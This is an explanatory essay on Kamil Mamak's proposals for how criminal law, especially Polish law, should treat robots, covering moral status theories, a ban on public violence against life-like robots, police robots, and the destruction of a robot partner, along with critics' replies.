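# Kamil Mamak on criminal law and robots as victims and perpetrators of crime

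## Who Mamak is and what rights he thinks robots could have

Kamil Mamak is a Polish criminal lawyer and philosopher who studies how criminal law should deal with robots, both when people attack them and when they cause harm. Legal systems today treat robots as property. If a stranger smashes a delivery robot, the victim is the company that owns it, and an owner who smashes his own robot has normally committed no offence. Mamak argues that some robots deserve protection beyond their value as property because mistreating them affects the people who live among them, whether or not a robot itself can be wronged.

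Mamak earned a doctorate in law from the Jagiellonian University in Kraków in 2018 and another in philosophy from the Pontifical University of John Paul II, also in Kraków, in 2020, according to the Behaviour in Crisis Lab's profile *Kamil Mamak*. The profile lists him as an assistant professor of criminal law at the Jagiellonian and a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Helsinki in RADAR, a group that works on the philosophy of robots and the ethics of AI. It predates his best-known book, and his rank has probably changed since. Radio Kraków's report on the European grant he won for a project on robots and criminal law gives his title as "dr hab.", a Polish qualification above the doctorate. A bookseller's page for his *Digital Revolution and Criminal Law* lists him as a professor at the Jagiellonian.

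Routledge published Mamak's *Robotics, AI and Criminal Law* in September 2023, with 2024 as its copyright year. The book has 144 pages and eight chapters. After an introduction, it covers the moral status of robots, robots as humans, the mistreatment of robots, sex robots, relations with robots, religion, and police robots. Only the religion chapter's title mentions artificial intelligence as well as robots. In the other chapters, Mamak keeps to machines that have bodies and act in the physical world among people. Sex robots, the subject of the longest chapter after the introduction, suit this approach because their buyers are paying for a body that resembles a human one.

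He calls his method phenomenological. Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the standpoint of the person who has it, and Mamak starts from how people experience robots as well as what robots are. Someone who watches a man kick a robot dog may flinch while knowing that the dog feels nothing. Mamak treats this reaction, which examining the robot alone would not reveal, as a fact that lawmakers may have to deal with.

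Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. The publisher's page carries praise from Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law in Basel, who calls it "a must for lovers of androids", and from the philosophers David Gunkel and Sven Nyholm. Publishers collect such praise to sell books, so it is poor evidence of how the field received this one. Mamak's earlier work did get some attention from colleagues. The editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?*, by Gunkel, Anne Gerdes and Mark Coeckelbergh, presents his 2021 article as a study of how people's concern for robots might bring them into conflict with the law. The field is small, though, and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are also the leading defenders of one of the theories Mamak assesses in that article.

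### Some law

Mamak takes most of his cases from Polish law, which divides punishable acts into serious ones, called crimes, and petty ones, called contraventions. Contraventions have their own code. Damaging another person's property can be either a crime or a contravention, depending on the value of the damage.

The offences in his cases also require intent, which includes knowing the facts that make the act punishable. A guest who leaves a party in someone else's coat, believing it is his own, has not stolen it. Machines that look like people make such mistakes more likely and more serious.

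The remaining distinction is between legal subjects and legal objects. A legal subject is a human being or an artificial person, such as a corporation, that can hold rights. A legal object is something that subjects own and use. In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* (2021) Mamak puts robots among the objects, together with pets and farm animals. The comparison with animals shows that the law can protect an object even from its owner. A farmer may lawfully slaughter his animals, but a court may punish him for treating them cruelly. A legislature could likewise restrict what people do to robots, including their own, without making robots legal persons.

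### The routes to moral status

Mamak argues briefly that robots could have rights, because law is a tool and lawmakers can give legal standing to nearly anything. Ships, for example, have had it because there was a need. Whether robots *should* have rights is a harder question, which the literature ties to moral status. A being has moral status if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. Such a being is called a moral patient, meaning that others can wrong it.

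The most widely accepted way to decide who has moral status is to look at a being's properties. On this view, a robot that can feel pain or is aware of itself belongs in the moral circle. Mamak has four objections. Philosophers disagree about which property matters, and about what consciousness or intelligence is. The other two objections come from Gunkel, who argues that appealing to properties mostly postpones the discussion, and Coeckelbergh, who argues that nobody knows how to check whether a robot is in pain, since even the inner states of other humans are hard to read.

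The philosopher John Danaher has tried to avoid the last difficulty with what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that a robot behaving roughly like a being with moral status should have that status too, whatever is going on inside it. Mamak regards this as the most practical answer available to anyone who thinks properties matter, but it may be less practical than it looks. In *Etyczny behawioryzm i zwrot relacyjny jako dwa przejawy antyantropocentryzmu* (2024), a Polish study of ethical behaviourism and its main rival, Maciej Musiał points out that someone still has to choose which behaviours count and how close "roughly" must be. Making that choice requires interpreting what lies behind the behaviour, which brings back the problem Danaher wanted to avoid.

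Another approach goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that people have no duties to animals but should still treat them kindly. On Kant's account, a man who has his old dog shot because it can no longer work for him does the dog no wrong, but he damages the humane qualities he needs for dealing with people. Kate Darling, who writes on the ethics of robots, has developed the analogy between animals and robots. Mamak lists this among the approaches to moral patiency, which is slightly odd, because on a Kantian argument of this type all the duties are owed to humans and the robot has no moral status. A similar argument from virtue ethics is that a man who torments a robot is acting cruelly, which can be a fault in him even if he never goes on to hurt a person.

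In Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's relational approach, a robot's moral status comes from the relations people form with it and from its place in language and social life. One does not need to establish what a robot is before working out how to treat it. This fits how people behave around machines, but Mamak finds it the least clear of the approaches when the interests of a robot and a human conflict. His view is understandable, since relations with robots differ from one household to the next.

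Finally, the political scientist Joshua Gellers draws on environmental ethics to argue that if trees and rivers can have moral standing as parts of a larger whole, technological artefacts might have it too. But some versions of environmental ethics put humans first and others deny them any priority, so a lawmaker who turned to it for guidance would find opposite answers.

None of this is firm enough to support a change in criminal law. People must be able to know in advance what a criminal statute forbids, and courts must be able to apply it. A ban on harming conscious robots would meet neither requirement while nobody can say which robots are conscious. Mamak therefore bases his proposals on human interests, which places him nearest to the Kantians and lets him leave the status of robots open. He remains interested in that question. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists his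 forthcoming paper "In defense of artificial suffering", which is about a kind of machine that some writers think should not be built.

### The case against robot rights

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who titled a 2010 essay "Robots should be slaves", holds that human well-being comes first and that people owe machines nothing. She knows that the word "slave" evokes the dehumanisation of people, but replies that dehumanisation is wrong only when its target is human.

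Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, agree with her about human well-being but think she still concedes too much, because calling a robot a slave already places it among the beings that someone could enslave. In their view, a robot is not the kind of thing to which one could either grant or deny rights. They base this on phenomenology, which Mamak also draws on. For them, being human means living in a body among other people, and artefacts become extensions of that life, as a cane does for a blind person. Mamak starts instead from how a robot appears to the person facing it, and he finds reasons to protect some robots.

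Most of Birhane and van Dijk's arguments do not apply to a law made for the sake of humans, because such a law gives the robot no rights. One of their arguments even supports Mamak. They recall Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a stranger who was in fact an actor. The actor suffered no injustice, but some of the volunteers were badly shaken by what they thought they had done. Birhane and van Dijk say that a robot "slave" is in the actor's position, and that the only possible victims are the person who has made himself a slave owner and perhaps society at large. They allow that society may have reasons to reject practices that make people worse, which is very close to Mamak's premise.

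Their complaint about priorities does apply to Mamak. They hold that the debate over robot rights draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm through biased decisions, exploited labour and loss of privacy. Mamak can answer that he is also concerned with human welfare, but then he has to show that the harm he wants to prevent is large enough to deserve a legislature's time. They also object to popular talk that treats intelligent machines as if they already existed, and a statute that singled out robots for looking alive might encourage that confusion.

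Bryson's position poses a different challenge, because she would rather settle the matter at the design stage by not building robots to which people would owe anything. If manufacturers can avoid making machines that evoke sympathy, there is less need for criminal law. Mamak accepts this reasoning in at least one setting. In a 2023 paper listed on PhilPeople, he and a co-author argue that military robots should not look like humans.

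### Neanderthals and the body

In *Humans, Neanderthals, robots and rights*, Mamak (2022) says that robots will never have all human rights, even if they are our moral equals. By contrast, *Are superintelligent robots entitled to human rights?* (2022) argues that if superintelligent robots had a higher moral and legal status than ordinary adults, because of their greater psychological capacities, they should be entitled to human rights as well.

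Mamak argues that people made the law for themselves, so its content reflects the kind of bodies they have. A being with a different makeup would not fit that law, and even a fairly small difference could create a need for new rights. Neanderthals were biologically very close to us, yet in his view the law could not simply count a living Neanderthal as a human. Robots differ from us much more. Counting them as humans would be anthropocentric, and it could also harm them, because the law might overlook things that matter in their lives but not in ours.

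Mamak had already written about the Neanderthal in *Czy neandertalczyk byłby człowiekiem w rozumieniu prawa karnego?* ("Would a Neanderthal be a human being for the purposes of criminal law?", 2017), where he imagines that a scientist has brought one back to life. The Polish homicide provision punishes whoever "kills a human". Neanderthals belong to the genus *Homo*, but the lawmakers had only modern humans in mind. Under the criminal code, a human is mature enough at 17 to bear full criminal responsibility and can understand and control his actions.

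Mamak then considers the alternatives. Animal protection law would protect the Neanderthal poorly, since unlawfully killing a vertebrate carried at most two years in prison when he wrote, while killing a person could carry a life sentence. The code could protect Neanderthals exactly as it protects humans, but it could not hold them responsible in the same way if they turned out to have a different moral sense or less control over their drives. They would then be like a person the law regards as insane, who cannot be guilty of murder but whose killer can be. Mamak finds this solution incomplete and expects that new legislation would be best.

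The 2017 article is more cautious than the later paper. Its answer depends on how Neanderthals would behave. If they understood legal norms as well as we do, Mamak says, the criminal code would not need to distinguish between them and us. By 2022 he has concluded that the law cannot count them as human. Strikingly little of the earlier argument concerns bodies. The age of maturity is partly a bodily matter, but the argument rests mostly on understanding and self-control, which are capacities of mind. The comparison with insanity also arguably counts against him, because a single code handles that very large difference between people by changing only their liability and keeping their protection the same.

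Neanderthals may also be an awkward example because they may be too similar to us. Susan Peeters and Hub Zwart (2020), in *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*, describe how researchers who once saw Neanderthals as brutes increasingly regard them as basically human and find it harder and harder to say where the difference lies. If there is no difference that matters, the existing law for humans would cover a revived Neanderthal.

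Whether different bodies require different rights, or only different applications of the same ones, depends a lot on how abstractly one states the right. Mamak mentions privacy, free expression and holidays as examples of human rights, and says that some human rights would transfer to robots and others would not, but he doesn't sort them. Paid leave exists for people who get tired and have lives outside work, so a right to holidays, stated literally, seems the clearest one to drop. Stated as a right not to be worn out by one's job, it might entitle a robot with joints that wear down to maintenance. Free expression hardly seems to depend on the body. A robot would need privacy more than we do if its manufacturer could read its memory.

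Human law already makes allowances for bodily differences. Pregnant workers get leave that their colleagues do not, and wheelchair users can demand ramps, but nobody concludes that either group has a separate set of human rights. So small differences don't seem to require a separate set of rights, as Mamak thinks they might.

Mamak asks whether a robot is dead if its body is destroyed while all its data survive online. A right to life for beings who can be restored from a backup would have to specify whether it protects the body or the data, and the human right to life doesn't settle which. Voting rights would be even harder to adapt. If a robot could copy itself overnight, "one person, one vote" would let whoever owned the most hardware decide elections. Reinterpreting the principle would not solve this, so a legislature would have to decide what counts as one voter. Mamak's thesis is most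 convincing for beings that people can copy, back up or repair without limit. But the same reasoning makes his "never" look too strong, because if the body determines the rights, a robot with a sufficiently human body and only one life to lose ought to get human rights.

Raffael Fasel (2025), in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, also wants to keep robots in a legal category of their own, but to protect humans. Critics fear that rights for robots would blur the line between people and machines and so weaken human rights. Fasel thinks the fear is justified, and that the danger comes from basing a robot's rights on its individual characteristics. If a robot had rights because it was highly intelligent, then by the same test an infant or an adult with a severe cognitive disability would seem to have a weaker claim than the robot. He proposes granting any such rights by group, according to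 what he calls a robot's "quasi species", an idea adapted from his work on animal rights.

The two proposals are compatible, and Fasel's gives a reason, missing from Mamak's, why separate rights for robots need not put human rights at risk. Both depend on being able to sort robots into kinds. Animals are sorted mostly by descent, but robots have no descent, and their owners can quickly give them new software or a new body. Even the definition of a robot is uncertain, as Mamak, Kokkonen and colleagues acknowledge in the subtitle of *Robot kingdom* (2025), "on the difficulty of finding the definition of robots".

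*Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs*, a 2024 conference paper by Mamak, argues that two robots with the same features should be treated differently if only one looks human, because mistreating the human-looking one is more dangerous for people. The Neanderthal paper also bases a robot's protection on its body, but because of the life the robot itself might lead rather than what other people see.

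## Should violence against robots in public be an offence?

A man who kicks a robot dog in the street without damaging it has probably committed no offence, whether or not he owns it. In *Should Violence Against Robots be Banned?* (2022), Mamak proposes punishing him in either case. Mamak sets aside the dispute over robots' moral status by considering only violence in public, and defends the ban as a way to protect public morality, the shared standards of conduct in public places. He makes the same case in his 2023 book.

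His argument has four steps:

1. Polish law forbids certain acts in public, though they are lawful and harmless in private, because they distress the people who witness them.
2. Violence against robots that look alive distresses witnesses in the same way, and they regard it as morally wrong.
3. A coherent legal system treats similar acts alike.
4. Polish law should therefore forbid violence against such robots in public.

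Two of the bans Mamak relies on come from the chapter on public decency in the Polish Code of Contraventions. Article 140, as Mamak quotes it, makes it an offence to behave indecently in public, for instance by going naked. The penalties range from a reprimand to detention, with fines capped at PLN 1,500. Article 141 covers indecent words, drawings and advertisements in public places, and carries the same penalties except detention. His third example, a ban on drinking alcohol in public outside designated places, is the weakest comparison. It comes from a 1982 statute on sobriety and alcoholism, so the legislature was presumably worried about what alcohol does to people as well as what passers-by have to see.

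In 1992 the Polish Supreme Court defined an indecent act as one that people should not have to expect at that time and in that place, given the customary norms of living together, and that therefore causes widespread condemnation and feelings of disgust, anger and indignation. The test is demanding because the act has to clash sharply with generally accepted norms. Many people look away when a paramedic treats a bleeding cyclist in the road, but nobody thinks the paramedic is behaving indecently.

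### What the offence would cover

Mamak suggests roughly this wording: "Whoever publicly treats life-like robots violently shall be subject to punishment." A robot is life-like if it looks like a human or an animal, however simple it is inside. It must have a body, because lawyers understand public places as physical ones. Abusing a chatbot would remain lawful, as would showing violence against robots on a big screen in a town square. The offender must act intentionally. The penalty would be a reprimand or a fine, with no jail and no criminal record.

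In January 2023 a woman on a night out in Brisbane kicked a robot dog in the head, the philosopher Robert Sparrow writes in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* (Monash Lens, 2023). Under Mamak's rule she would have committed a contravention whether or not she damaged or owned the robot. If she had broken someone else's robot, she would also have been liable for the damage. Accidentally tripping over it would not have been an offence.

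The same kick in her own living room would be lawful, as nudity is there, because no member of the public would have to see it. Mamak explicitly says that the law should not interfere with violence against robots in private.

Mamak's example of an unprotected machine is a sophisticated robot that looks like a stone. Kicking it in the street would be lawful, because passers-by would think they saw someone kick a stone and feel nothing. The robot would have less protection than a cheap mechanical puppy, however advanced its computer.

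This criterion is appealing because people can apply it before they act. Kate Darling's earlier proposal would protect "social" robots, meaning embodied, autonomous machines that communicate with people on a social level. Mamak objects that people often cannot see what role a robot plays, so an attacker might find out only afterwards that he had broken the law. It is much easier to judge whether a robot looks like a dog, and a criminal statute needs that clarity.

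But the rule excludes some robots that it should cover by Mamak's own reasoning. He introduces his subject with K5, a security robot that a drunk person in California knocked down and repeatedly kicked in 2019, and he opposes a *Wired* headline defending people's right to kick robots. K5 is a tall, rounded cone on wheels with no face or limbs, so it is hard to see how it counts as life-like. *The Almost People* (Ozturk, 2022), a doctoral thesis in law from Maynooth University in Ireland, argues that a robot's autonomy can be enough to make people attribute feelings to it, and points to the attachments people form with robot vacuum cleaners. If that is right, a robot's looks only roughly indicate whether passers-by will mind seeing someone kick it.

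Mamak wants to exempt artistic violence, and he mentions this together with the requirement of intent. But a performer who hits a humanoid robot with a hammer on a public stage does so intentionally, so the statute would need to state the exemption separately.

### Do people react as the argument requires?

The comparison with nudity and swearing depends on how people respond to violence against robots. Mamak cites several experiments on empathy, without giving their sample sizes. In one of them, Suzuki and colleagues used electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity, to compare people's responses to pain in human and robot hands. Mamak takes the result to show that humans can empathise with a robot's apparent pain. He also cites work by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues. As Ozturk describes it, they showed participants videos of someone mistreating or petting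 Pleo, a toy robot shaped like a baby dinosaur, and of people receiving the same treatment. The participants' neural responses to the robot and the humans were similar.

Ozturk also describes experiments in which people had to do something to a robot themselves. Horstmann and colleagues had robots beg not to be switched off, and some participants refused to switch them off while others took much longer to decide. Bartneck and Hu repeated Milgram's obedience study with a robot in place of the person receiving the shocks. Their participants hesitated at first, but when the experimenters urged them on, all of them went up to the highest voltage. Milgram also got many people to give what they took to be dangerous shocks to a human, so this obedience doesn't show that the participants didn't care about the robot. Still, the unease that these studies found falls short of the disgust and indignation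 in the Supreme Court's test.

The case of hitchBOT comes closer to what the argument needs, which is evidence that people condemn violence against robots and don't just find it uncomfortable. HitchBOT hitchhiked through several countries until vandals destroyed it in Philadelphia in 2015. Fraser and colleagues analysed tweets from before and after its destruction, and according to Mamak, the users regarded what the vandals did as morally corrupt. But hitchBOT had a name, a public following and an owner, and people condemn the destruction of other people's things anyway. Mamak observes that the media do not report the destruction of a toaster, but hitchBOT's travels might explain the coverage better than the fact that it was a robot.

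Much of this evidence concerns people who watched a video or read a story. Mamak also mentions the stir over videos of people kicking and pushing Boston Dynamics robots. His proposed offence would cover only violence committed in a physical public place, not watching such a video, and people standing next to a robot may react differently from people looking at a screen. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster and colleagues describe a wide gap between powerful anecdotes about futuristic robots and the few controlled experiments, which have used comparatively primitive ones. They ask whether people see a robot as having a mind worth protecting only in anecdotes and in demonstrations that companies designed to create that impression.

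To show that the public might accept his law, Mamak cites a 2020 survey by Lima and colleagues, in which online users mostly opposed specific rights for AI systems and robots but favoured protecting them from cruelty. This supports a law against robot abuse, but a different one from Mamak's. A right against cruelty would belong to the robot and apply even in private, whereas his offence gives the robot no right and lets its owner beat it at home. Mamak himself says researchers need to find out what limits people would accept on their own behaviour.

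Mamak uses another study by Lima and colleagues to argue against an obvious alternative, teaching people that robots cannot suffer. Its participants held automated agents responsible and wanted to punish them despite attributing no mental states to them. Mamak infers that people's reactions to robots do not depend on their beliefs about robots' inner lives. But the study was about blaming robots, and pity may work differently. Someone who learns that a robot dog feels nothing might stop minding people kicking it but still be angry at it for knocking over a child.

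### Other reasons for a ban

Blay Whitby called for limits on the abuse of robots in 2008 because he feared that people who got used to it would become violent towards other people. He drew on the supposed effects of violent video games, but Mamak replies that the many studies of these games have not produced strong evidence for them. Darling's proposal rests partly on a similar worry. In *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, Selinger describes Darling's main point as a warning against letting people get used to mistreating humanlike robots. Mamak accepts that his view has something in common with Darling's, but he does not need to show that robot abuse leads to anything worse.

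Sparrow is also not persuaded that violence towards machines leads to violence towards living things. He thinks violence towards machines can still be wrong because of the attitude it expresses. He asks the reader to imagine an ex-partner laughing gleefully while using a baseball bat to beat a robot made to look like the reader. It would be hard not to see this as a sign of how the ex felt, whether or not the ex ever hit a person. Someone who treated "male" robots well and "female" robots badly would likewise be showing sexism.

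Mamak's view requires less proof than these. He doesn't have to show that violence against robots leads to harm to people, or defend a theory of vice. He only has to show how onlookers react. But he has little to say about what is wrong with the act itself. The ex in Sparrow's example would be doing something just as hateful in a locked garage, and Mamak's law would permit it. Anyone who shares Sparrow's reaction to the example will probably think the presence of an audience is the least important thing about it.

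Ozturk would instead model the offence on cruelty to animals. He compares German, Italian and Irish law and argues that animals are protected largely according to how closely their behaviour and expressions of pain resemble ours. Robots that seem to suffer could then qualify on the same basis. The pattern is less clear than he suggests, since by his own account German law protects cephalopods, such as octopuses, which hardly resemble us. The animals most like us are also the ones whose suffering people have least reason to doubt, so legislatures may have based protection on suffering rather than resemblance. Since cruelty laws apply at home, Ozturk's offence would presumably also cover violence against robots there, which Mamak's does not.

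Ozturk cites Mamak in two footnotes in his discussion of legal protection for robots, but he does not examine the argument from public morality or test his own proposal against Mamak's. In *Robots*, a chapter for criminologists, Lintvedt and Sandvik (2025) report the argument in one neutral sentence.

### Too many offences?

Sparrow grants that other people's distress gives him some reason not to kick a robot dog, but he thinks the reason is weak, because whatever he does, even when it is clearly right, will upset some people. This is a serious problem for Mamak, whose four steps would support a ban on men kissing each other in public in a town where most people are disgusted to see it. He needs some way to tell which reactions the law should support. He can't get this from coherence with the existing rules, since the Supreme Court's test is itself about widespread reactions and prevailing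 norms.

Mamak acknowledges that other unpleasant behaviour, such as spitting and screaming, is mostly legal. He replies that violence against robots is a new problem, which may grow as robots become more life-like and more common, and that lawmakers should discuss it well in advance. He may be right about the trend. Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Need the Ability to Navigate Abusive Interactions*, write that researchers are seeing more and more abuse of robots in public, and Oravec (2023), in *Rage against robots*, describes recent attacks, sabotage and bullying. This is a reason to have the discussion early, but it doesn't explain why kicking a robot should be an offence when spitting on the pavement is not.

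Some legal scholars argue that modern states already punish too much, and that using criminal law to enforce morality makes this worse. Mamak answers that the offence he proposes would put nobody in jail, and that anyone who rejects it as overcriminalization should also reject the ban on public indecency. The comparison works against critics who accept the indecency ban, but those who think it already goes too far can agree with him, because a legislature can also make its law more coherent by repealing offences.

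In an older debate that Ozturk recounts, Patrick Devlin believed that shared morality holds a society together and that society may use the law to preserve it. H. L. A. Hart objected to punishing people for immorality that threatens no harm, but he accepted that the law may protect people from offensive displays in public, which is different from policing what people do in private. Mamak's ban is therefore easier for a liberal to accept because it leaves private violence alone, although Sparrow's example makes that same feature look arbitrary.

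It is also unclear why Poland would need a new provision. If violence against robots provokes widespread disgust and indignation, as Mamak claims, it already meets the Supreme Court's test, and a prosecutor could rely on Article 140. If it doesn't, his case for the ban fails. He does not discuss this problem. His best answer is probably that a separate rule would tell people more clearly which robots they may not kick, and that it would be milder, since Article 140 allows detention and his offence would not.

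Mamak openly discusses what he calls the moral side effects of the ban. Robots would gain some protection in public, although that is not the aim. People might also come to believe that robots matter for their own sake, because law can change morality. He cites the legal philosophers Kimberley Brownlee and Richard Child, who think law can lead moral opinion and give the recognition of rape within marriage as an example. Mamak acknowledges that opponents of robot rights could hold this against his proposal. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) reject such rights in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, so they would have little reason to welcome a law that might lead people to support them.

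This admission makes it harder for him to say that the ban avoids the question of moral status. The legislature would not have to answer that question, but the ban might influence how everyone else answers it. The ban could also help create the reactions that are supposed to justify it, since people who grew up with it would presumably find violence against robots more shocking than people do now.

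### Police robots and humanoids

Mamak gives a separate argument for protecting police robots in *How Should the Law Treat Attacks on Police Robots?* (2022) and in a chapter of his book. He treats an attack on a police robot as an indirect attack on the police and the state. He compares such robots with police officers on duty, whom the law protects more strongly, and proposes special protection for robots that perform official duties. The robot's appearance should not matter on this argument, so a box on wheels would qualify if it was doing police work.

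The comparison with police officers works only if the law gives them extra protection because of the job they do. If it protects them because they are people whom the state sends into danger, that reason does not apply to a machine. Police cars are also part of police work, but most people would probably call smashing one property damage. Mamak could reply that a robot carries out police duties itself, for instance by giving citizens orders, while a car only transports the officers who do.

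Such an offence also raises a political difficulty. Lintvedt and Sandvik note that police forces in some US states have used Spot, the Boston Dynamics robot dog, in house searches. Since the robot can do so little, they suspect that it is used to intimidate people. Sparrow thinks that some hostility to robots that spy on people and police them may be a sign of a healthy democracy, and he suggests that there may be reason to give police and military robots "the boot". He and Mamak both see a kick at a police robot as aimed at the institution behind it. Mamak thinks this is a reason to punish the kick more severely, while Sparrow thinks it may justify the kick.

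The ban on public violence treats a humanoid and a robot dog alike, because both are life-like. In *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs*, Mamak ranks the humanoid higher because of the harm to people, which he says would be indirect and only sometimes direct. An abstract for the 2024 workshop where he presented the paper adds that such treatment could be degrading for humans. The law professor Ryan Calo took a similar view when the Daily Dot asked him about a man who had attacked Pepper, a humanoid robot clerk, because he thought it had an attitude. Calo was inclined to think that attacking a humanoid might deserve a heavier penalty than ordinary vandalism, because people project life onto such machines.

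This argument differs from the one about onlookers, and it is hard to reconcile with Mamak's objection to Whitby. If the indirect harm is that people who beat humanoids become more violent, he needs the kind of evidence he found missing from Whitby's argument. If the harm is degradation, his position is closer to Sparrow's, because a robot shaped like a woman can represent women in a way that a robot dog cannot. But then it is unclear why he should exempt what people do at home.

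Mamak accepts that a human shape places extra burdens on the people who use a robot. A ban on violence against such robots in public would make passers-by share those burdens. A company that gave its delivery robots a face and arms would create a legal duty for everyone on the pavement, few of whom had any say in the design.

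## Destroying a robot partner, and choosing between a robot and a human life

Mamak's ban on violence in public would not cover an attack inside someone's home. He considers such an attack in the case of Inga, who has lived for 40 years with a robot called Otto. She eats with Otto, cuddles up to it during films, has sex with it and says she loves it, though she knows it has no inner life. Friends treat the two as a couple and give Otto presents. A guest starts kicking Otto and, despite Inga's screams, continues until the robot is beyond repair and its data is unrecoverable. The police conclude that no crime has occurred, because a 40-year-old robot is scrap.

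Mamak thinks the guest has committed a serious wrong against Inga and that criminal law should recognise it. He does not need to show that she truly loves Otto. He points out that courts look at what couples declare and how they live, without investigating whether they really love each other.

### What Polish law offers Inga now

Under Article 124 of the Polish Code of Contraventions, destroying someone else's property is only a contravention if the damage does not exceed PLN 800, roughly €190 (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2026, May text). Above that amount, Article 288 of the Criminal Code normally applies, with three months to five years in prison (Kancelaria Sejmu, 2026, July text). The limit was PLN 500 (Sobiech, 2024) when Mamak wrote about Inga. It rose to PLN 800 on 1 October 2023 (Sobiech, 2025), so destroying a robot worth PLN 600 is no longer an offence under the Criminal Code.

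If Otto is worth PLN 300 as scrap, the guest has committed a contravention and faces detention, restriction of liberty or a fine. The police in Mamak's story are right only that the guest has committed no crime. Inga might also invoke Article 126, which forbids destroying someone else's object that has non-monetary value, such as, in Mamak's example, a person's only photograph of their grandparents. But the penalty is a fine or a reprimand, so a vandal risks more for breaking a cheap chair than for tearing up the photograph. This supports Mamak's complaint that the law undervalues attachment.

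Poland used to take such losses more seriously. Its 1932 Criminal Code punished taking or damaging another person's thing of non-material value with up to two years' detention or a fine. The drafters explained that the offence was only loosely connected with property, because it protected a person's right to something without market value. Mamak says that if the Criminal Code contained a rule like Article 126, criminal law would already protect relations with robots. Parliament could give him much of what he wants by bringing back the old offence, without mentioning robots.

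Ownership would still be a problem. Articles 124, 126 and 288 all require the harmed person to request prosecution, and in a property case that person is usually the owner. If Inga has leased Otto from its manufacturer, the company may see no reason to pursue the guest over an obsolete machine. The passage of time also weakens her position, because a robot loses market value as she grows more attached to it.

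Mamak's more basic objection is that a conviction for damaging property would misdescribe what the guest did, even if Otto were expensive and Inga owned it. Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos have made a similar argument about smartphones and other personal devices. They suggest that if such a device is part of its user's mind, as some philosophers believe, an attack on it could count as an assault on the person. Mamak needs only the more modest claim that the relationship matters regardless of the robot's price.

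### Making the attack a crime

To show that his proposal would not be entirely new, Mamak points to relationships that Polish law already protects. Article 196 of the Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for offending religious feelings by publicly profaning an object of worship. The believer does not have to prove that God exists, so Mamak reads the article as protecting a relationship whose other party may not exist. Article 261 punishes the desecration of monuments, even those with no material or artistic value, because of what people honour in them. Immediate family members, including domestic partners, may refuse to testify against each other, even though this can make it harder for a court to establish the truth.

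These analogies are weaker than he needs. Believers and people who honour a monument share their attachment with many others, while Inga's attachment is hers alone. The rule on testimony keeps the state from interfering in a relationship, which is different from punishing an outsider who destroys one. Article 126 is a much better comparison because it protects one person's attachment to one thing, including at home.

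Mamak proposes a crime committed by "whoever destroys a robot that is a domestic partner with a person". He leaves the penalty open because he mainly wants the law to recognise the act as a public wrong, one that concerns the community as well as the victim. The authorities could prosecute only if the harmed person asked them to. That person would be Inga, regardless of who owned Otto.

"Domestic partner" already has a meaning in Polish law. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that it requires emotional, physical and economic ties, including a common household as the economic tie. Mamak believes Inga and Otto meet all three conditions, because in his view only the human needs to feel the emotional tie. But the court's definition covers a relationship between two people, so Otto, as a robot, cannot qualify whatever his ties to Inga. Parliament would need to write a separate definition for robots.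 If it kept the requirement of a physical tie, a widow who spent every evening talking to a robot she regarded as a friend would get no protection. Mamak also discusses friendship in his 2023 book, but he asks for criminal protection only for love.

The damage must be irreversible, so a guest who only broke Otto's arm would be guilty of property damage at most. The attacker must also know about the relationship. A burglar who smashed Otto without knowing what it meant to Inga would not commit the new crime. A guest who knew and destroyed Otto could be guilty of both the new crime and a property offence.

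Mamak's wording covers "whoever" destroys the robot, and he does not want the owner to decide whether to prosecute. A leasing company that deliberately scrapped Otto could therefore apparently be guilty, though his example doesn't show this. Companies are probably a more common threat to such relationships than violent guests. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) lists discontinued platforms, server migrations and updates that alter an artificial partner's personality among the causes of unwanted separation. But if an update erased the Otto that Inga knew and left its body intact, a court would have to decide whether the company had "destroyed" a robot.

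### Sweeney's reply

The philosopher Paula Sweeney answered Mamak in 2023. She accepts that losing a robot partner could be as devastating as losing a human one, but denies that love is a reason to protect the robot by law. In one of her examples, Inga has devoted her life to writing what she believes is a masterpiece. Tristan, who dislikes her, destroys the manuscript, and she falls into a long depression. Sweeney calls this despicable, but doesn't think Inga's love should give the manuscript special protection in criminal law, and she argues that the same applies to love for a robot.

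Mamak's article already contains a partial answer. Article 126 would arguably cover the manuscript, so Polish law attaches some weight to what a thing means to someone. He treats robots differently from the dolls and holograms that some people say they love because, he argues, people respond to robots as more than machines, and such relationships may become common enough to matter socially. This may be a good reason for parliament to deal with robots first, but it doesn't show that Inga's loss is worse than the writer's. A general offence covering both would be fairer.

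Sweeney also considers whether Otto deserves protection as a partner and not just as a beloved object. Mamak cites Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save only one of two drowning people and may choose his wife. Sweeney replies with the example of Tiên, who has a low opinion of people in general and whose closest companion is her dog, Bo. A wave sweeps Bo and an unknown child out to sea, and Tiên probably has time to save only one. Sweeney says she must save the child, even if nobody else loves it. Love can break a tie between beings of equal moral standing, but it cannot raise a being's standing. Even the husband's choice may be excusable rather than right.

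This objection isn't strong against Mamak, because he says that Inga's love doesn't raise Otto's standing and that Otto remains property. He compares an ordinary supermarket pot with a similar one from the Ming dynasty, which the law may protect more strongly without giving it any moral status. Otto's extra protection ends when Inga dies. So Sweeney's description of Mamak's proposal as giving robots rights is misleading.

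Her complaint about fairness has the same problem. She fears a two-tier society in which the law protects some robots but lets people mistreat the rest because nobody loves them. But her argument, like Mamak's, does not assume that robots have an inner life, and if they have none, this arrangement wrongs no robot. Her stronger point is that lawmakers might later extend the principle to people and animals, giving less protection to those who are unloved. Mamak rejects that extension in advance, saying that the law protects a wife for her own sake and that an offence based on her husband's love for her would degrade her.

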